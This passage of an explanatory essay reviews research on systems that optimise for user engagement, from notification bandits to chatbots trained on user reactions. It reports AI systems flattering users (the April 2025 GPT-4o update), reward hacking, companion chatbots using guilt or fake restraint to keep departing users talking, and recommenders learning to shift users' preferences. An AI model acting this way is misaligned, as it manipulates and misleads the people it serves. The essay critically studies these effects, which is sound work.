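The company also found that a message works best when the learner has never seen it before. An ordinary bandit finds the best option and then keeps using it, which destroys this advantage. Duolingo's version lowers the score of any message the learner has seen recently. The penalty shrinks over time, following the same forgetting curve that the app uses to estimate how quickly people forget words. The research paper's title refers to a "sleeping, recovering" bandit, in which some messages "sleep" on days when they are unavailable to a particular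 learner, and a message "recovers" its appeal while it is out of use.

Duolingo reports that within weeks of starting its live test, more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the bandit helped tens of thousands of new learners return. The app sends millions of reminders a day, so the effect on a typical learner may be small despite the large total. Some of the personalisation is also quite coarse. For example, Duolingo says a "Time for [language]" message works very well for people learning Chinese but is usually not the best choice for people learning English.

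### Prompts that depend on the moment

A simple bandit estimates how well a message works on someone in general, while a contextual bandit estimates how well it works in the present situation, such as on a cold Saturday morning. The software in the Fitbit trial was a contextual bandit, although most of the information it used to predict a person's response changed slowly or not at all. By contrast, some health apps react within the hour to what a person is doing.

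*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a contextual bandit for people with high blood pressure who are trying to eat less salt. When the phone detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant, the software calculates a probability of sending a notification, based on the time of day, the type of day, the weather, the person's current activity and whether she has opened the app in the past week. It then sends a notification with that probability.

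The team had to choose three timescales. The software makes a decision whenever someone arrives at a shop or restaurant, which the team expected to happen two to four times a week. It measures success over the next 30 minutes, and it updates its rule for each participant only twice, after two and four months. More frequent updates would have been expensive, and each would have had little new data to use. For the first two months, the app sends a notification on a randomly chosen 80% of visits. At two to four visits a week, each person has only about three to seven visits without a notification, too few to establish how that person behaves on such visits. The team's statistical model therefore combines estimates for the whole group with estimates for each individual.

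The system records a success if the participant opens the app within those 30 minutes. The aim is for her to choose food with less salt, but a phone can't detect that. Opening the app is a reasonable proxy at first, when people need it to look up alternatives. Later it may fail for the people the app has helped most. A woman who has learned which soups to buy no longer needs to look them up, so the system records a failure and becomes less likely to send her reminders, even if they still help her keep up the habit. Gonzalez and colleagues foresaw this and accepted it, partly because people get tired of notifications.

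In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) describe three other apps of this kind that they helped to build. HeartSteps, the walking app, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, based partly on how many the person has already had. Oralytics, for people at risk of dental disease, decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, using recent brushing data from an electric toothbrush, the date and time, and how much the person has been using the app. MiWaves also decides twice a day whether to send a message, in its case to young adults who want to cut down on cannabis, but it has to rely on what they report about themselves.

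All of these apps can choose to send nothing, which the reminder emails and Duolingo's bandit were not designed to do. Sending nothing is often the right choice when someone is driving or has already brushed her teeth. It also produces useful data, because the software can compare what people do with and without a prompt in similar situations.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that the feedback loop makes these systems hard to study, because a small change to the software can alter much of what it records afterwards. They recommend logging every decision along with the inputs and software version that produced it, so researchers can later work out why someone received a prompt.

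### Telling personalisation from luck

At the end of a trial, the software's estimates will differ from person to person, but these differences alone don't prove personalisation. The software may forecast that suggestions work much better at home than elsewhere for one woman, and the reverse for another, yet both forecasts could be due to chance. Thompson sampling picks actions partly at random, people's step counts vary for many reasons, and a few long walks after suggestions at home would be enough to produce the first forecast.

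*Did we personalize?* (2023) examines this problem using data from 91 HeartSteps users. The HeartSteps team had expected three features to help with personalisation, including the user's location and engagement with the app. For some users, the software's forecasts seemed to depend strongly on one of these features, but among 91 people some striking cases should be expected by chance. If each user had a 10% chance of showing a convincing pattern by luck, about nine would show one.

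Researchers can use resampling to check whether apparent personalisation is due to chance. They use the trial's data to simulate users who resemble the real ones in most respects, but for whom location, for example, makes no difference to how well suggestions work. They run the same learning software on these simulated users many times and count how many in each run appear to respond differently at home. Any such differences must be due to chance, because the researchers removed the real effect. Suppose 15 people appeared to respond differently at home in the actual trial. If at least 15 simulated users do so in 30% of the runs, the trial provides little evidence that the software was personalising by location. If that happens in only 1% of the runs, chance is a poor explanation.

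The researchers have to rerun the learning software itself, because its choices affect which data it collects. Someone who happens to respond well at home early on will get more suggestions at home, so her data will differ from what a fixed experiment would produce. The same method can test a single person's pattern by simulating her many times without the effect. A positive result would show only that the software had picked up a real difference. Testing whether acting on that difference made her walk more would require a comparison group.

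### Deciding whether to send anything

A bandit that optimises only for the next response will send too many messages when it could also send none. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, explain this problem in *Should I send this notification?* using the company's notifications. If the reward is an opened notification, the software will always send one, because even a small chance of an open is better than none. The harm comes later, when the user learns to ignore notifications or turns them off.

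Reinforcement learning over a long horizon counts those later costs. The Twitter team set out to maximise this sum:

value = y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

Each y is 1 if the user opens a notification and 0 if she doesn't, and the first y is for the current notification. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future opens count. With γ = 0, only the current notification counts. With γ = 0.9, opening the tenth notification after the current one counts about 0.35 times as much as opening the current one.

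Suppose a user has a 5% chance of opening today's notification. If she ignores it, her chance of opening each of the next ten falls by 1 percentage point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, sending the notification gains 0.05 expected opens now and loses 0.95 × 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.056, later, so not sending it is slightly better.

It is hard to measure how much ignoring one notification reduces a user's chance of opening later ones. In Twitter's records, people who had just opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next one, and people who had just ignored several were less likely to. But someone who reads Twitter only at weekends would show the same pattern even if notifications had no lasting effect on her. O'Brien and colleagues therefore assumed that only a fraction of the pattern, κ, was causal, and tried different values of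 κ. For each value, they worked backwards from the distant future to find when sending was better than waiting. This produced a table of thresholds for six types of user and for each run of opened or ignored notifications. The system sends a notification only if the predicted chance that the user will open it exceeds the threshold.

They tested several versions on Twitter users for 33 days and compared them with an existing system, whose thresholds engineers had set by trial and error. *Is now a good time?*, a later poster by the same team (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues), adds a version they tuned to focus on the types of user for whom their model worked well.

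| Version | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Planning ahead, κ = 0.2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Planning ahead, κ = 0.4 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Planning ahead, κ = 0.2, tuned | +18.0% | −13.2% | +2.3% |

In the original paper, O'Brien and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the system sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and slightly more people used Twitter each day. But sending everything attracted even more daily users, and the most successful version increased notifications by 18%. Planning ahead makes a system send less only when the costs it counts are large enough, and 33 days may be too short for many people to get annoyed and turn notifications off. A system that counts future opens also has an incentive to make the user more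 responsive, which a one-step bandit lacks.

A randomised experiment is a better way to measure the effect of sending no message than guessing κ. Meta (2022) describes one on Instagram, in which the software dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%. The engineers then trained a model on the results to predict, for each user, the effect of sending a daily digest of stories rather than nothing.

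LinkedIn's system chooses whether to show a push notification on the phone's screen, show a badge on the app's icon, or send nothing. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, trained a neural network on past sequences of user situations, actions and outcomes to learn which action tended to precede a given outcome. The outcomes include clicks, visits and a penalty for sending too much. Engineers specify a good but realistic outcome, around the 70th percentile of past outcomes, and the network produces the action that usually went with it. In a one-week test, visits rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68% compared with LinkedIn's earlier reinforcement-learning system.

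The most elaborate of these systems also decides when to make its next decision. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe how it works on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. One part of the software schedules the next time to consider a user, perhaps in 40 minutes or in ten hours, and another part decides at that moment whether to send anything. The software earns a reward when the user becomes active that day and loses some if she has a bad experience, such as one that leads her to turn notifications off:

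reward = positive outcome − λ × negative outcome

The company chooses λ and can change it without retraining the software. A low value makes the software more likely to choose messages that increase activity, even if they annoy users more.

Once a user has opened the app on a given day, another push can't earn the positive reward again. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that, as the evening went on, the software became more likely to send pushes to people who usually use Douyin a lot but had not yet opened it that day. It became less likely to send them to people who rarely use Douyin, because they were unlikely to open it at all.

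In a 14-day test, this system raised the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.28% and reduced the number of people who revoked notification permission by 1.9%, compared with a system that scheduled pushes a day ahead. One component also reduced the share of users who received more than 30 pushes a day by 9.3%. Better timing can evidently benefit both users and the company, at least when the system it replaces performs poorly.

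### From opened messages to purchases

Most of these tests lasted between one and five weeks, but Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) report an 11-month randomised trial in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*. All three work for aampe, which supplies the system. The trial involved 8.8 million users of a restaurant and grocery delivery app who had not used it for some time. The system managed messages for 90% of them, and the other 10% got the delivery company's usual messages.

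The software used Thompson sampling to choose the parts of each message, such as the greeting and the offer, along with the time and the channel (push notification, email or text). Marketers added and revised parts for the first four months. For the remaining seven, the set of parts was fixed, but the software continued to learn.

| Increase over the usual messages | First 4 months | Last 7 months |
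|---|---|---|
| Days with an app open directly from a notification | 65% | 57% |
| Days with any engagement | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Days with a conversion, such as an order | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The effect on purchases is much smaller than the effect on message opens. One likely reason is that many people who tapped a notification would have opened the app that day anyway. The paper also doesn't report how many messages each group received, so some of the software's extra opens may have come from sending more messages.

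The increase in conversions is barely distinguishable from zero. The margin of error was ±0.24 percentage points in the first four months and ±0.27 in the last seven, when it was larger than the estimated effect. With almost 8 million people in the group, a 0.3% increase could still be worth a lot of money. But it amounts to three extra days with an order for every thousand that would have happened anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the software having gained much control over what people buy.

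Jeunen and colleagues conclude that the software can sustain its gains without marketers for several months, although marketers increase them. The claim that the gains last without marketers is well supported for opens and engagement, where the effect remained clearly positive, though it started to decline towards the end of the trial. The claim that marketers increase the gains is less certain, because the period with marketers always came first. The decline after the marketers stopped might reflect the fixed library or users getting used to the messages.

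Clicks also overstated the benefit of a new system on Kuaishou, another Chinese video app. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that the system, which chooses which videos to promote in notifications, increased the click rate by 1.58% but the number of daily users by only 0.18%.

One response is to reward the software for something closer to lasting use. Pinterest, where people collect images, wants to know whether a recommendation will bring someone back over the following weeks, but by then it is hard to tell which recommendation brought them back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that someone would become a regular user. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week, and compared the roughly 4% who then became regular users with the rest. Given one person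 from each group, their model picked out the future regular user about 65% to 70% of the time.

When a team at Pinterest adjusted for how many images each person had seen, a high rate of clicking on images predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving images predicted a higher one. Without that adjustment, clicks had also looked like a good sign. Pinterest now rewards its ranking software for saves and deeper exploration, and treats opening an image and leaving within a second as a bad sign. It uses rewards of this kind for both notifications and its main feed.

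Such signals are probably better than clicks, but the analysis behind them is observational. People whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes returned about two hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. Longer sessions might make people return sooner, but it is equally possible that people who like Pinterest both stay longer and return sooner. In that case, keeping someone on the app for an extra ten minutes would not make them return sooner.

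## Language models that write the messages and learn from users' reactions

The software in the Fitbit and Duolingo trials could send only messages that people had written or checked in advance, so anyone worried about misleading messages could have read them all. A language model that writes each message as it is needed can make an open-ended range of appeals, and designers can inspect only a sample of what users receive.

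Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, compares messages written by language models with older templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for a name or a product. Templates are easy to audit, but people learn to ignore them. A language model can write messages that mention the rain outside or a customer's usual order, and that appeal to curiosity one day and convenience the next. It can also write that only one item is left when that is false, without anyone at the company deciding to lie. If messages about scarcity attracted clicks in the past, a system that learns from clicks may produce more of them, whether or not they are true.

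Open-ended writing also changes how the system learns. A bandit keeps a running estimate of how well each option works, which is practical when there are twelve options and each is sent many times, but a newly written message has no past results. Companies therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will react to a message. They can use its predictions to pick the best of several drafts, which leaves the language model unchanged, or to retrain the language model to write high-scoring text more often. In the systems described here, the reward model learns from many people's reactions together, so it predicts what works on users in general rather than on one particular person.

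### Notifications written for clicks

Staff at Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, can write only a few thousand notifications a day, far too few for the videos people upload. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's automated replacement for this manual writing. One model writes a description of a video from its images, speech and title. A second model turns the description into several notifications in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. A reward model then picks one.

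Clicks influence this process twice. The team trained the writing model on about 70,000 past notifications, keeping only those that attracted enough clicks, led to long viewing and drew few complaints. It trained the reward model on live tests in which different users received different notifications for the same video. Without that restriction, a dull sentence about a famous singer would look better than a good one about an unknown singer. Given two notifications, the reward model identifies the one with the higher click rate about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

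In a live test lasting several days, the new system's text replaced 85% of machine-written notifications. The click rate on machine-written notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those written by people, the click rate rose by 4.03%. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%, or about 67 extra people for every 100,000. Most of the extra clicks must therefore have come from people who would have opened Kuaishou that day anyway, as probably happened in the food delivery trial. A language model also wrote the older notifications, so the test doesn't show that either system writes better notifications than a person.

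Bie and colleagues also explored using the reward model to retrain the writing model, but have not adopted this. Clicks depend heavily on details such as a celebrity's name or a specific number, so a model that learned to maximise predicted clicks could start adding names and numbers that are not in the video. This would be reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. Picking from finished drafts has the same risk, but it is smaller because the reward model can only choose among things that the writing model was already likely to write.

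### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta retrained a model on users' reactions and described the work in unusual detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers wanted to train the chatbot on these hearts because the usual method relies on paid annotators, whose judgements may differ from those of ordinary users.

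They first checked whether hearts were associated with continued use. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings. These are only correlations, like Pinterest's finding about session length.

The team then built a reward model that estimates the probability of a heart, given a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They trained it on a million examples and included enough hearted replies to make up 10% of them, because at the natural rate there would have been only about a thousand. Given a hearted reply and one without a heart, the finished model scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. Its average score for a new chatbot version also predicted the change in hearts that Meta later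 observed, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

Finally, the team trained the chatbot on three rewards at once. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both based on annotators' judgements, and the third predicted hearts. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and the training made the best one more likely. A penalty discouraged large departures from the chatbot's original behaviour. The team trained three versions, changing only the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

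| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The moderate version gained about 97 per million, with a margin of error from 7 to 187. That margin is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many.

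The helpfulness score fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both. Tripling the weight on hearts therefore reduced helpfulness further without adding to the safety violations. Han and colleagues overstate the results when they describe the gains as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The retrained chatbots sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. This happened because users often give a heart when they close a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The reward model could not distinguish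 replies that caused users' affection from replies that only coincided with it.

However, goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version had about 2 percentage points more replies with "bye". If such replies still attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, the extra ones would raise hearts by only about 2%. The remaining 26 points must have come mainly from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters most.

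This is the clearest evidence that training on users' reactions changes how a chatbot behaves. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, so that weight caused the more cheerful tone, the goodbyes and the losses elsewhere. A small group can also shape everyone's chatbot, because people who never send a heart still get the cheerful version trained on other people's hearts.

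Meta's experiment measured how much people liked the replies, not whether the replies changed their minds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested training aimed directly at persuasion. The researchers trained a small open model in stages, then had 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier stage that trained it on conspiracy websites. A further stage used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded earlier readers more than the other. That stage had almost no additional effect (0.03).

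Of these examples, the last stage is the closest to a loop in which a model learns from measured changes of mind, but it had no detectable effect. The pairs came from the same collection as the previous stage's arguments, so they may have contained little that was new to the model. A larger model with fresh data from its own readers could do better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One user jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled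 their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

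OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no serious problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that could influence the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because, if the training taught the model to please people, users' approval would make the fault look like an improvement.

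By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

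*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, narrowed them to a handful and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH, and more of them came back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking, but the company chose it on the basis of the test results. OpenAI later restored an earlier version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also included among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

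It is unclear how much of this the thumbs-up signal caused. OpenAI's engineers concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and Meta's experiment makes this plausible. But the same update also changed ChatGPT's memory and used more recent data, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, saying that several changes may have combined. It has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. The A/B test supports the narrower conclusion that users preferred the new version as a whole and returned to it more often.

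### Return visits and the choice between models

The selection of HH shows a second way for users' reactions to influence a chatbot. Even if a company leaves return visits out of the training reward, it can release each of several models to a sample of users and keep the one that brings the most people back. This resembles PushGen's choice among drafts, except that the company is choosing among whole chatbots. The method is slow and crude, but a company that repeats it with every update will gradually favour whatever makes people return, including chatbot behaviours that nobody thought to measure.

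By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for OpenAI. A company spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but return rates count a user who comes back because her last answer was good the same as one who comes back because only the chatbot agrees with her. The reporters' newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may also use ChatGPT more.

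In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model. It validated users less and recognised signs of distress better, but some people complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then OpenAI was also letting people choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

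Some users were still attached to the old model in 2026. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them protested, partly because the newest model, GPT-5.2, seemed colder to them. They had tried the alternatives and wanted the warmer one, so not every such preference should be treated as a mistake. The protest also shows that OpenAI has an incentive to keep its models flattering, since a less flattering one can drive users away, at least in the short run.

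It remains unclear whether OpenAI trains its models to increase return visits. A target for daily users doesn't establish this, because the company could meet it with new features, lower prices or advertising. Return visits are also hard to train on. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts, and Pinterest had similar trouble linking later visits to particular recommendations. Choosing between finished models by how often users return avoids this problem, since nobody has to work out which sentence brought the user back.

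### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Companies market companion chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. These chatbots are an obvious place to look for training aimed at engagement, because their makers usually earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, and longer use tends to bring in more revenue.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, one of these apps, tried to make its chatbot as engaging as possible. The company started with a language model that is tiny by present standards and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. It then trained a reward model on records of what users did after each reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success only if the user sent another message. The chatbot drafted four replies at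 a time and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model was used only to choose between drafts, not to retrain the chatbot.

Chai's label discourages the chatbot from saying goodbye, since a graceful farewell is almost always the last message in a conversation. If a user writes that she has to catch a bus and the chatbot wishes her a good journey, she puts her phone away and the system records a failure. A reply that gets her to send one more message counts as a success, even if she misses the bus. Meta's chatbot had the opposite incentive and learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of conversations.

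In A/B tests, this selection made conversations up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues also tried predicting whether a user would press the button that asks for a different reply, which is a sign of dissatisfaction. They followed groups of new users for 30 days to compare the labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
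| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest people a month later. Avoiding replies that annoyed people barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. A company that cares about next month's users therefore has a commercial reason not to maximise the length of today's conversations. The figures are all relative to a chatbot without a reward model, so readers can't work out how many extra people stayed. If 5% of users had been active on day 30, for example, a 30.3% increase would bring that to 6.5%.

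Because the company assigned users to versions at random, the experiment shows that selecting replies by predicted engagement made people talk for longer and return more often. It didn't examine the content of the winning replies, which may have included better stories or pleas to stay. Conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to content, since a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

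### What companion chatbots say when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined the moment when users say goodbye to a chatbot, which is when a reward for continued conversation would matter most. A farewell gives an app a clear sign that the user is about to leave. In three sets of records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

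The team tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used an emotional appeal to delay the exit. The other five apps did so in 37.4% of replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer without her, and others hinted at something interesting she would miss. A few described physically holding her back.

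De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such appeals work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five appeals, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people saw a short exchange with one of these appeals or a neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved like that.

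| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

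The team accurately describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, but the ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone writes again after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective appeal kept people for about 80 extra seconds. One such delay is a minor nuisance, but the delays could add up for someone who talks to a companion several times a day.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made participants more curious, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got an ordinary goodbye, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The appeal worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite, and one reassured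 the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". These extra messages are a poor sign of interest, yet Chai's simplest label would count the chatbot replies that prompted them as successes.

The ratings in the last column of the table suggest which appeals might remain in use if a company learned from long-term use instead. Guilt and physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the promise of one more thing did not. A system that tracked only retention could therefore drop guilt and restraint but keep the promise, which was the most effective appeal, and few complaints would reveal the problem. This is a guess based on people's reactions to an imaginary app, and they might find the promise more irritating with repetition.

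These experiments show that emotional appeals increase engagement, but not that learning from engagement produced the appeals. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions to the chatbots, or from a side effect of adapting a general model. The chatbots may also be imitating fiction, where characters often beg someone not to go. Chai had trained its early model on novels. The app rankings don't identify the cause either. Chai had the lowest rate of appeals among the five commercial apps, even though it had publicly described choosing replies to prolong conversations. But its methods may have changed in the two years between the studies, and the apps differ in many other ways.

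A company could adapt Meta's experiment to test whether rewarding a companion chatbot for continued conversation makes it more likely to try to stop users from leaving. It could train two copies identically, except for giving only one that reward, and then count how often each did so.

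## How a system can learn to change or single out its users

A system that earns a reward whenever someone opens a message can raise its total in two ways. It can get better at choosing messages for the user as she is, or it can turn her into someone who opens more messages. Designers usually intend only the first, but a count of opened messages doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose people who are angry about politics check a news app more often than people who read it for the football. If some articles make readers angry about politics, recommending them will raise the app's future reward, even if nobody at the company wants angry readers.

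### When steering pays

Say an ordinary message earns an average reward of 0.5. A steering message earns only 0.2, but it shifts the user's interests so that every later message earns 0.8. Over ten messages, the totals are:

ordinary messages only = 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

steering message first = 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4

Steering gives 0.3 less reward than not steering on the first message and 0.3 more on each later message. The totals are equal over two messages, and steering gives the higher total over three or more. A system that maximises only the next message's reward never steers, because steering gives 0.2 on that message and not steering gives 0.5. If a system discounts future rewards over an unlimited run of messages, as Twitter's notification software did, steering gives the higher total whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

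The steering message can raise the average total over ten messages even if it often fails or drives some users away. If it changes only one user in five and leaves the rest as they were, the average is 5.24. If a quarter of users quit for good after seeing it and the rest change, the average is 5.6.

Software can find this strategy without any concept of persuasion. While exploring, it sends the steering message to some users and records that they open more of the messages that follow. Reinforcement learning attributes part of that later reward to the steering message, so the software sends it more often. The strategy is harder to find when a change takes dozens of messages to build up, because random exploration will seldom produce the right sequence.

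Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this result. In their theorem, a user has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her, because the later gains outweigh any initial loss. In their example, a man dislikes conspiracy theories. Recommending the first one lowers the system's reward by 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and each later recommendation adds 100.

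Making the system short-sighted, an obvious remedy, can cause a different problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the next headline less. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait reduces clicks over time. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

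### Steering by learners that look one step ahead

A system can also learn to steer its users when it is rewarded only for immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. On a news site, the recommender can change who keeps visiting or what each visitor clicks on. Such shifts are often welcome. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake, and their braking changes the data it receives.

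Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner will exploit a shift that its designers don't want it to exploit, using a simple game in which the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that maximises only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

The team then ran many copies of the learner in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own cooperation in the previous round, so they scored well and the selection process copied them, even though no learner took future rewards into account.

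OpenAI's choice between candidate chatbots was a similar kind of selection, so it could have favoured a version that changed its users even if training rewarded only the next reply. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this.

On a simulated news site, showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to visit again. With selection between copies of the recommender, it predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed readers' interests more and the audience faster. It caused larger shifts than an equally accurate recommender without selection, but only when accuracy was above 60%. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

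One possible remedy is to keep moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its users, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This worked well in the game but failed on the simulated news site, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that other remedies are needed.

### Tracing the route through the user's interests

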